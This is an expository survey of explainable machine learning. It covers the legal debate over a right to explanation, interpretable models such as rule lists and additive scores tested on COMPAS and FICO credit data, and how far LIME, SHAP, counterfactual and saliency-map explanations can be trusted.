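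Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied that this reading mixed up separate parts of the law. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a specific decision, which is what people usually meant by a right to explanation. Before deciding, a lender can explain only how the system works, including what kinds of data it uses and what the score is for. Afterwards, the lender can also tell an applicant which of her data counted and how heavily.

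The GDPR mentions that kind of explanation only in Recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble. An earlier draft had included the right, and Wachter and colleagues inferred that legislators had deliberately left it out of the final text. In their view, the GDPR provided only a "right to be informed" about the system in general. Even if a right to explanation did exist, it would apply only to significant decisions made solely by automated means. A landlord who looked over each score before refusing anyone might therefore avoid it.

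Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, answered both papers. They accept that no single provision is labelled a right to explanation, but deny that the right is "illusory", and they base it on Articles 13 to 15. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) is more doubtful. It describes Article 22 as mainly a right to stop the processing unless a human reviews the decision, and warns that countries may interpret the mixture of binding and non-binding texts differently.

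Most of the disagreement is about whether "the logic involved" means the logic of the system or the logic of one person's decision, a question the courts later had to settle. The answer matters much less when people can read the model. Wachter and colleagues note that if a company fully discloses a simple or linear model, people can in principle predict the reasons for a decision before the company makes it. A description of the system is then enough. The dispute was heated largely because people expected the models to be opaque.

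It also influenced researchers who had no part in the legal argument. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people and found that they often referred to the GDPR. They credit the debate with helping push AI towards explainability. The claim that a right to explanation existed therefore seems to have changed research before anyone knew whether it was correct.

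### Counterfactuals as a compromise

Wachter and Mittelstadt still thought that the GDPR contained no binding right to explanation, but they thought people should get explanations. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell started from why a person might want one: to understand the decision, to contest it, or to find out what to change to succeed next time. They argued that she can do all three without knowing how the model works inside.

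"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" gives the example of a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received it with £45,000. If a model gives the score *f*(*x*) = *s*, a counterfactual is an input *x*′, ideally as close as possible to *x*, for which *f*(*x*′) = *s*′, the result the person wanted. The idea of the closest possible world comes from philosophers' work on statements about what would have happened. A counterfactual describes what the model responds to, which may have nothing to do with how the world works. If a lender's model favoured Capricorns, for example, it could be true that an applicant would have got the loan with a different birthday. That would not help her manage her money, but it would give her strong grounds for a complaint.

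The proposal was meant to suit both companies and regulators. Companies would not have to publish their models, which they often regard as trade secrets. Regulators could avoid demanding an account of the inner logic of networks with more than ten million parameters, which might be impossible to explain to a layperson. In return, companies would offer counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, including those in which a human took part. This goes well beyond what Wachter and colleagues thought the GDPR required.

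"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" tested counterfactual explanations on a neural network that scored law students using their earlier grades, their law-school entrance test results and their race. A score of 0 was average. One Black student had a test result of 28 and a score of −0.77. The counterfactual explanation was that the student would have had an average score if their test result had been 33.5 and they had been white. Because the explanation included a change of race, it showed that the network used race, without anyone having to examine the network's internal workings.

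In the same experiment, a white student with a test result of 18.3 learned only that a result of 34.9 would have produced an average score. The statement was true, but it did not mention race, even though the same network had scored both students. A person who reads only her own counterfactual may therefore miss discrimination that harms other people. The counterfactual also depends on how closeness is measured, so a company that chooses the measure has some control over which reasons people hear. Before the researchers adjusted for the different ranges of grades and test results, their method produced a counterfactual in which the white student needed a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible.

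### Which tradition these works favoured

On the whole, these works favoured explainability research. The most cited technical papers explain models after training, and Goodman and Flaxman hoped to measure influence from outside the model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations that don't require opening the black box, though they also say that interpretability is very important and that researchers should pursue it. But a company can more easily accept a proposal that lets it keep its model and its secrets than one that requires it to start again.

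*Accountable Algorithms* is harder to place, since a company can commit to either a points table or a neural network. Kroll and colleagues observe in a footnote that choosing an uninterpretable system when an interpretable and governable one is available is itself a design decision. This is close to Rudin's starting point, but Rudin wants the company to justify its choice, while Kroll and colleagues decline to say that any approach should be forbidden.

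### Understanding a rule and justifying it

Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) influenced how both traditions test their work. According to Rong and colleagues, it defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, which covers both readable models and post-hoc explanations. It also distinguishes three kinds of evaluation. For a tenant score, an application-grounded evaluation might have housing advisers use the explanations in real disputes, while a human-grounded evaluation might have members of the public guess the scores of invented applicants. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a proxy measure, such as the number of rules in the explanation.

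Evaluating explanations with automatic measures instead of people costs the least, and only about a fifth of evaluation projects involve people. This is a serious weakness, because automatic measures may not match what people find useful. In the 97 papers that Rong and colleagues reviewed, explanations tended to make people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on how well they did in tests of their understanding.

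In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Selbst and Barocas argued that people who understand a rule perfectly may still not know whether it is a good one. Selbst had defended the right to explanation, and Barocas had co-written *Accountable Algorithms*. They distinguished rules that are too complex to follow from rules that people can follow but that rely on connections that make no sense to them. Simplifying a model helps only with the complexity. To judge whether a rule is justified, people also need to know why its developers chose it, including what they were trying to predict, which data they used and which alternatives they rejected. Much of that information is in the developers' records of how they built the model, if they kept any.

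Goodman and Flaxman simulated a cautious lender that estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, with a margin of error, and lends only if the bottom of the range is above 90%. Applicants of every race have the same 95% chance of repaying. All the white applicants get loans, but no non-white applicants do when non-white people make up less than 30% of the population, because the lender has less data about them and its estimates are less certain. The lender could state its rule in one sentence and prove that it applied the rule to everybody, but a court would still have to decide whether it may refuse people because it has too little data about others like them.

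## How is a model built so that people can read its decisions?

Readable models are older than machine learning. Rudin traces them to 1928, when the criminologist Ernest Burgess devised a score to predict which prisoners would violate parole. The score gave prisoners points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Doctors have since written hundreds of scores by hand. Interpretability researchers want similar models, but with rules and numbers that an algorithm chooses because they predict well.

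### Four readable forms

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies decides the case. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give a list that predicts whether a defendant will face a new charge within two years:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict a new charge.
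3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Anyone can apply this list without a computer and quickly find something to object to. For example, it classifies a 19-year-old man with no previous offences as a likely reoffender, but not a woman of the same age and record.

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. The endpoints where it makes predictions are called leaves, and a sparse tree has few of them. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) shows a tree that predicts whether someone will be arrested. It predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three previous crimes, and no arrest for anyone else aged 26 or over. For people under 26 with three or fewer previous crimes, the prediction depends on juvenile crimes and, again,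 on the number of previous crimes.

A point score adds up a few whole numbers. Rudin's example has five lines and estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of release. It adds a point for two or more earlier arrests and another for being 18 to 24 at release, and it subtracts one for being 40 or older. The risk printed beside each total *s* is 1/(1 + e^(1 − *s*)). A 20-year-old with no earlier arrests scores 1, a risk of 50%, and a 45-year-old with the same record scores −1, a risk of 11.9%.

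An additive model is a more flexible point score. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

*f*(*x*) = *g*₁(*x*₁) + *g*₂(*x*₂) + … + *g*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

A reader can look at the curve for age, for example, and see exactly what the model adds at 30 or at 60. Almost any fitting method can produce the curves. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) train a small neural network for each feature and for some pairs of features. Readers don't need to understand the networks' parameters, because a graph of each network shows everything it does.

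The best form depends on the data. Rules suit yes-or-no facts and combinations of them, such as being both young and male. Additive models are more natural when most features are amounts or durations, since a rule would have to split each one at a few thresholds.

### How an algorithm finds the best small tree

An algorithm that cared only about accuracy on past cases would keep adding leaves. The usual remedy is to charge for each one. The algorithm looks for the tree with the lowest value of

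error + λ × number of leaves

where the error is the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong, and λ is the price of a leaf. Suppose λ = 0.005. A tree with 3 leaves and 34% error scores 0.34 + 0.015 = 0.355. A tree with 12 leaves and 33% error scores 0.33 + 0.06 = 0.39, so the smaller tree wins. The larger one would need an error below 29.5% to justify its nine extra leaves. But if λ were 0.001, the scores would be 0.343 and 0.342, and the larger tree would win narrowly. Someone has to choose λ, and the choice amounts to a decision about how much accuracy to give up for a shorter model.

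Finding the best tree is difficult because there are far too many to try. Traditional methods are greedy, meaning they choose the most useful first question, then the most useful question for each resulting group, and never revise an earlier choice. Rudin says such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Users also can't tell whether a disappointing tree is the best available or the method missed a better one.

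Exact methods avoid trying every model by proving that large groups of models can't contain the best one. Angelino and colleagues do this for rule lists with an algorithm called CORELS, which adds a penalty of λ for each rule.

1. The algorithm records the score of the best complete list it has found so far.
2. It builds other lists one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it adds up the errors that the existing rules already make and the charge for those rules. Later rules cannot undo these errors, because the first rule that applies decides the case, so no longer list that starts this way can score lower than this sum.
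3. If the sum is at least as high as the best score so far, the algorithm discards the unfinished list and every list that begins with it.
4. When no unfinished lists remain, the best list found is certain to be the best there is.

For example, suppose the best score so far is 0.355, λ is again 0.005, and the four rules in an unfinished list already misclassify 34% of the training cases. The list's sum is 0.34 + (4 × 0.005) = 0.36, which is above 0.355, so the algorithm can ignore the millions of lists that start with those four rules. It also drops rules that apply to too few people to offset the 0.005 each rule adds to the score. When two unfinished lists contain the same rules in a different order, it keeps only the more accurate one.

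Similar reasoning works for trees. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) proves that the best tree can't have more leaves than the best score so far divided by λ, the penalty per leaf. If the best score so far is 0.355 and λ is 0.005, the limit is 71 leaves, since a tree with 72 would score 0.36 even if it made no errors. Exact search can produce substantially more accurate trees. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) compared three methods on tic-tac-toe positions, allowing each a tree with 16 leaves. Its own method was 90.9% accurate, compared with 86.9% and 82.4% for the other two, partly because one of them wasted leaves by repeating splits already made in its tree.

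CORELS usually finds the best list within seconds and proves that it is the best within about ten minutes. The proof covers only one set of training data, one value of λ and one collection of candidate conditions, and a tree or an additive model might still do better.

### A rule list against COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues wanted to know whether courts needed a secret score to predict reoffending. They used records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected on people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014. After they removed incomplete records, 6,907 people remained, 46% of whom faced a new charge within two years.

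The researchers divided the records into ten parts, trained CORELS on nine, tested the resulting rule list on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and they counted 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0%. The results varied by almost two percentage points between parts, so this difference doesn't show that either is more accurate. The lists were stable, with seven of the ten containing essentially the same three rules.

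Rudin counts more than 130 factors in COMPAS, while the rule lists use only age, sex and the number of previous offences. More factors mean more chances for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. Rudin adds that COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and that judges, who are supposed to consider this separately, may not realise it has been left out. A judge reading a rule list can quickly see that the charge is missing.

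The comparison is limited because CORELS learned from people in the same county, whereas experts designed COMPAS using surveys and their own expertise. Reducing COMPAS's ten-point score to yes or no also discards some of its information. Neither method is much more accurate than predicting "no new charge" for everyone, which would have been right 54% of the time. Still, the result weakens the argument that COMPAS's accuracy justifies its secrecy.

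### The FICO challenge

The second case is a public competition in explainable machine learning held in 2018 by the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which produces the best-known American credit score. Rudin describes it as a request to build an opaque model and explain it afterwards. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), her team's paper on its entry, gives a milder account in which FICO asked for explanations of the model as a whole and of single predictions, but did not necessarily ask for a model that people could read. The team, based mainly at Duke University, submitted a readable model anyway.

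FICO supplied about 10,000 applications from homeowners for credit secured on their homes, with 23 features from credit-bureau data. The task was to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account. About half did, because FICO had selected risky applicants by a rule it didn't disclose.

The Duke model is additive, with an extra layer. One of its features is an "external risk estimate", in which higher numbers mean lower risk. Everyone with a valid estimate starts at −1.094 points. The model adds 0.768 if the estimate is below 81, another 0.595 if it is below 76, another 0.748 if it is below 71 and another 0.782 if it is below 64. An applicant with an estimate of 78 therefore gets −0.326 points, and one with an estimate of 33 gets 1.799. The training procedure does not allow negative additions, so a better estimate can never make an applicant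 look riskier. FICO had asked for this property in several features.

The team sorted the 23 features into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. The model turns the points in each group into a probability of default, then combines the ten in a weighted sum to get the final probability. The team gives an applicant reasons by listing the groups and features that added the most to it.

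*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares this model with many others, again using ten rounds of training and testing. The table shows some of the results. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than chance. XGBoost is a popular program that adds up the predictions of many trees. "Prepared" features are those the Duke team had already cut at thresholds, as in the example above.

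| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Additive model with one layer | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| XGBoost, prepared features | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Most accurate neural network, prepared features | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| XGBoost, original features | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| IBM's rule-learning method | 71.1% | 0.621 |

The Duke model's lead over the opaque models with prepared features was small compared with the variation of about two percentage points between rounds. Preparing the features made the most difference, and it helped every model that the team tested with and without this preparation.

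The Duke team received a special recognition award, and first place went to an IBM team that had also submitted a readable model. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), IBM's model consisted of two rules with three conditions each and was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best models. The judges had shown the explanations to data scientists who knew the field and asked them to predict the model's output. A model with two short rules is bound to do well in such a test. However, the same method had a weak AUC when the Duke team measured it. The rules only sort applicants into two groups, so they are of little use to a lender that wants to rank applicants or move its threshold.

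### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that making a model interpretable often doesn't reduce its accuracy, particularly when the data are a table of meaningful features. In her New York electrical-grid project, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed set of data. Correcting errors that interpretable models had helped to expose improved the predictions much more.

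Statistical theory offers one reason why a simple model may lose little. A flexible model can fit accidents in its training data that won't recur. Rudin and Carlson give a bound for an algorithm that picks one model from a finite set *F* after seeing *n* training cases. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|*F*| + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

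In the Broward County experiment, CORELS had about 122 candidate conditions, which can form roughly 28 million lists of up to three rules. With 6,217 training cases and δ = 0.05, the square-root term in the bound is about 0.04, so a short list's error rate will rarely be more than four percentage points higher on new people than on the training data, provided the new people resemble the people in that data. The guarantee is weaker for a much larger set of models. The bound also does not show that any short list has a low training error.

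Rudin expects an accurate simple model to exist because of the Rashomon argument, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. When data is limited, there are usually many models with almost the same accuracy, even though they make different predictions for some people. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes some simple ones. When very different algorithms do about equally well, as they did on FICO's data, that suggests the set is large.

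This argument makes it plausible that a good readable model exists, but doesn't prove it for any particular dataset, and Rudin presents it as a theory that could still turn out to be wrong. Even if such a model exists, finding it may take a lot of computing and expertise. The argument also matters for accountability, because when two equally accurate models disagree about an applicant, the company could have chosen either one, so "the model predicted it" is a poor reason for refusing her.

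The case for readable models is weakest when the input is raw images or text. A single pixel or letter means almost nothing, so the model has to construct useful features itself, and deep neural networks are very good at this. The Duke team chose an additive model for FICO because each of the 23 features already meant something to a person. Rudin and Carlson accept that deep learning leads in computer vision. Rudin's answer is a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical examples, such as the head or throat of a particular kind of sparrow. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were derived from. A reader can see which parts the network matched but not how it judged them similar, so the network is less readable than a rule list.

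For tables, the dispute has become harder to settle since Rudin wrote, because opaque models have improved. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets and found that newer neural networks performed as well as or better than boosted trees, the family that includes XGBoost. One of the strongest is TabPFN, a large neural network that is trained in advance on artificial tables and needs no further training on the user's data. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) reports that TabPFN has beaten the previous best models on a wide variety of tasks. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that an earlier version did less well in independent tests than in its own paper, but that version 2.5 substantially outperforms carefully tuned trees. A readable model that only matches XGBoost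 may therefore no longer match the best opaque model. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some understandable structure inside the network, but far too little for a loan officer to be able to read the model.

Readable models have become more accurate. Laub and colleagues report that their insurance model predicted better than traditional and opaque methods in most of their comparisons. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed for readability that outperformed older readable models on nearly all its datasets and did slightly worse than XGBoost on one. This implies that the older readable models were giving up some accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug research tasks in which opaque combinations of models were more accurate than trees and rule lists, but only by a limited amount.

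It is also hard to know in advance which readable form to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Short learned formulas and additive models with boosted curves were consistently the best at predicting a number. No method was consistently ahead at sorting cases into classes, such as "will default" and "won't", and measures of a dataset's complexity were not useful for choosing one. Methods that require the model to be small took much longer to train.

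Rudin's claim is well supported for credit and reoffending data of the kind described above, but much less so as a general rule. A lender can't learn from an average over 51 datasets how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model on its own applicants. Under Rudin's modest proposal, any organisation that introduces an opaque model would have to report how accurate readable models are at the same task, which would at least provide the missing evidence.

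### Does a readable model help its reader?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the common assumption that seeing how a model works helps people use it. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a model. Some participants saw a model with two features and others saw one with eight. Half of each group saw the model's formula, and the other half saw only its prediction. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference between groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

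The two-feature model was very simple. It multiplied the number of bathrooms by $350,000, added $1,000 for every square foot and subtracted $260,000.

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict before seeing its answer. Those who could see the two-feature formula made smaller errors than the other groups (*t* = −12.06, *p* < 0.001). Transparency alone wasn't enough, because participants who saw all eight features and their weights made the largest errors.

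The model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments, so they would have benefited from following it closely. Participants who saw the simple formula followed it no more closely than those who saw only the output of the eight-feature model (*p* = 0.5).

The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula adds value for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it values this apartment at $1,516,000, which is far too much. Surprisingly, participants who could see a formula corrected this overestimate *less* than those who couldn't (*p* = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices produced the same result (*p* < 0.001). The difference was not significant in either experiment for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, perhaps because it was less unusual.

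The researchers suspected that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the strange apartment. In a third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw any model, and those shown the formula no longer did worse. In the fourth, with 800 people, half were warned that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the formula again did worse on both strange apartments (*p* < 0.001 for each), but among those who were warned, the difference was not significant for either apartment (*p* = 0.996 and *p* = 0.101). This fits information overload, though other explanations are possible.

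The participants were members of the public using one kind of model for one task, and a loan officer who used the same model every day might learn where it fails. Still, people who can predict what a model will do don't necessarily notice when it is wrong, and the results suggest that predicting, which FICO's judges tested, is the skill that readable models help with most.

Being able to read the model helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves. They knew which apartments would fool it because they could see how heavily it weighted bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with an opaque model. Someone with time to study a formula for weak points, such as a developer or an auditor, may benefit much more from readability than someone making a decision with the formula in front of them.

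### What a reader still cannot see

A short model shows readers how it uses its inputs, but not whether those inputs are correct. In the 2018 version of the Duke model, an applicant for whom the bureau had no record or had made no investigation received 1.094 points for the external risk estimate, slightly more than someone with a poor estimate of 64 to 70. An applicant could see this in the table of points and object to it, but the table doesn't show whether her record is missing because of a clerical error. The external risk estimate is itself a summary of other risk markers, and the model doesn't show how it was calculated, so a readable model can still depend heavily on an input that readers can't examine.

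The data may also leave people out. Angelino and colleagues trained rule lists to predict whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they had stopped. Their larger dataset contained 325,800 people officers had frisked or searched, about 3.3% of whom had weapons found on them. The resulting rules are short and clear, but a reader could not tell from them that the data included only people the police had chosen to frisk or search.

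Leaving race out of a model doesn't stop other inputs from acting as proxies for it. When Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use race in Broward County, none of the best lists used it, and the researchers left it out of their main comparison with COMPAS. Yet both the lists and COMPAS wrongly predicted new charges for Black defendants much more often than for white defendants, and readers can't see this difference in errors from the three rules. Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more recorded crimes (4.4 against 2.6), and the lists use both age and previous offences.

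The reader also can't tell from the rules whether the developers chose the right thing to predict. The Broward County lists predict new charges, which depend on where the police patrol and whom they arrest as well as on who commits crimes. FICO's target treats someone who once fell 90 days behind and then caught up the same as someone who never paid again. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models shouldn't be used to make policy, because they don't show what causes reoffending and don't account for the different consequences of wrongly detaining someone and wrongly releasing someone.

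## How are the decisions of an opaque model explained, and how far are the explanations true?

A lender that can't interpret its own model can still test it by changing the income on a refused application, running the model again and seeing whether the decision changes. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search, three of the best-known explanation methods, all rely on experiments of this kind. They differ in which changes they try and how they summarise the results, so they can give the same applicant quite different reasons.

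LIME and SHAP produce feature attributions, which are numbers for how much each input contributed to the output. Counterfactual search looks for a similar case that would have received a different decision.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method for explaining models that are too complicated to describe as a whole. LIME fits a simple model around a single case *x*, much as a straight line can closely match a short stretch of a curve.

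1. The user divides the case into parts that people can understand, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph.
2. The program makes many copies of the case with random parts removed, and runs the opaque model *f* on every copy *z*.
3. It gives each copy a weight, π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²). Here *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weights shrink as copies become less similar.
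4. It fits a linear model to the outputs, using at most *K* parts and paying most attention to the copies with the largest weights.

In symbols, the explanation is

*g* = arg min Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *h*(*z*))², over all linear models *h* with at most *K* parts

The coefficients of *g* are the attributions. LIME is therefore a surrogate model that only has to be right near one case.

Someone has to choose σ, *K*, the parts and what removing a part means. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that some choices can't work. For example, no list of patches can explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the model responds to the colour of the whole picture. A linear model will also fit badly if *f* bends sharply even close to the case. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well *g* fits the copies and reporting the result to the user.

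### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it to divide a model's output among its features and called the result SHAP.

The method needs reference data to stand in for features that it treats as unknown. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the features in the set *S* have the applicant's values and all the others take values from the reference data. With no features known, *v*(∅) is just the average output for the reference data. The program then switches features to the applicant's values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the average. The result can depend on the order of the switches, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all possible orders. For feature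 *i* out of *p* features, this comes to

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)], summed over all sets *S* that leave out *i*

The values always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the reference average. LIME doesn't guarantee this. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: they add up correctly, they assign zero to a missing feature, and a feature's value never falls when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more.

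The proof shows that there is one correct SHAP explanation for each way of defining *v*, though people sometimes take it to mean that there is only one overall. There are many ways to define *v*. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of SHAP that differ in how they fill in the unknown features. Some use a fixed reference case. Others draw from real people's records, with or without preserving the connections between features, and others use only the records of people who received a particular decision.

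There are also too many sets to try them all, since 20 features give 2²⁰, or about a million. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, tries a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear model to the results. This is much the same as LIME, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. To make the calculation manageable, KernelSHAP usually treats features as independent, so it may run the model on unrealistic cases, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

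### Counterfactual search

The counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed come from a search for the closest case *x*′ that gets the desired score *y*′:

arg min over *x*′, max over λ, of λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The squared term penalises missing the desired score, and *d* penalises moving away from the applicant. The program starts with a small λ and increases it until the score is close enough. The distance is

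*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ, summed over all features *k*

MAD is the median absolute deviation, which measures how far a typical person is from the median for that feature. Suppose it is £8,000 for income and £2,000 for debt. A pay rise of £4,000 then adds 0.5 to the distance, while paying off £2,000 of debt adds 1, so the search selects the pay rise if both would work. Because the formula adds up absolute changes, it tends to produce answers that change only one or two features. Squared changes would spread small adjustments over all the features, which would be harder to describe in a sentence.

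Running the search from different starting points can produce different counterfactuals. A counterfactual can also be impossible, even when it is very close to the original case. In the law-school experiment, race was coded as 0 or 1, but the early counterfactuals gave students values such as 0.3 and −0.4 until the researchers restricted the search to the two real codes. Wachter and colleagues point out that almost the same mathematics produces adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to a picture that make a neural network misidentify it.

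### One refusal, several explanations

A small example shows how much these choices matter. A model refuses applicants who have both a low income and existing debt, and accepts all others. Its output is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance. One applicant meets both conditions, so the model refuses her.

The program first compares her with a reference applicant who has neither problem. If it switches income to her value before debt, the output stays at 0, because low income alone doesn't lead to refusal. Switching debt then raises the output to 1. In the opposite order, switching income produces the whole increase. Each feature's Shapley value is the average of 0 and 1, which is 0.5.

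We can compare her with a population in which 80% of people have low income and 10% have debt, independently of each other. The model refuses 8% of the population overall, 10% of people with low income, and 80% of people with debt.

- If the program switches income first, income adds 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02, and debt adds the remaining 0.90.
- If it switches debt first, debt adds 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72, and income adds the remaining 0.20.

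The Shapley values are therefore (0.02 + 0.20)/2 = 0.11 for income and (0.90 + 0.72)/2 = 0.81 for debt. They add up to 0.92, the difference between her 100% chance of refusal and the population's 8%.

Suppose LIME tries each of the four combinations of the two features once and halves a copy's weight for every feature it changes. The best-fitting linear model then gives both features 0.67. If each change instead cuts the weight to a tenth, both get 0.91. With the first set of weights, the linear model predicts 0.22 for someone with a low income and no debt, whom the real model would certainly accept.

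| Explanation | Low income | Existing debt |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, weights halve with each change | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| LIME, weights fall to a tenth with each change | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Shapley values, compared with an applicant who has neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley values, compared with the population | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Counterfactual | Changing it alone reverses the refusal | Changing it alone reverses the refusal |

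The rows are all correct, yet an applicant would draw different conclusions from them. The population comparison suggests that debt was the real problem and income hardly mattered, even though a higher income would have got her the loan. Income has a low value because most people in the population also have low incomes, so hers does little to set her apart. Whether that makes it a minor reason for the refusal depends on what "reason" means, which no calculation can settle.

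### Do the methods agree on real data?

Researchers have been slow to check their explanations. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from major conferences that introduced an explanation method, and found that a third offered only convincing-looking examples as evidence. Such examples show that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model. An explanation that looks strange may be a faithful description of a bad model.

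*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly explained models to customers and managers. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They worried when methods gave different top features, put them in a different order or disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against the applicant. They didn't mind if only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. One described two explanations of the same loan refusal in which a bankruptcy had opposite effects.

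The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on German credit data with 20 features, and worse again for news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. For pictures, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 when they ranked individual pixels.

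In a separate study, 25 people from universities and companies saw pairs of explanations for the same defendant and said which one they would rely on if the explanations disagreed. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Disagreement doesn't prove that any particular explanation is false, because some of the methods measure different things, as the two Shapley calculations above do. But the interviews suggest that many people who use the methods expect consistent explanations, and the separate study suggests that people have no good way to choose when the explanations conflict.

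### Explanations that barely depend on the model

A simple way to catch a bad explanation method is to break the model and see whether the explanations change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on saliency maps, which highlight parts of a picture.

In one test, researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, until nothing the network had learned was left. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a new network on them. The new network memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but could only guess at the labels of new pictures. A map that describes what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

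Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. People can easily find such a map convincing, since the outline of a bird is the part of the picture they would expect a network to use. Some other methods gave mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, for instance, a person could still make out the bird after much of the network had become random, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely.

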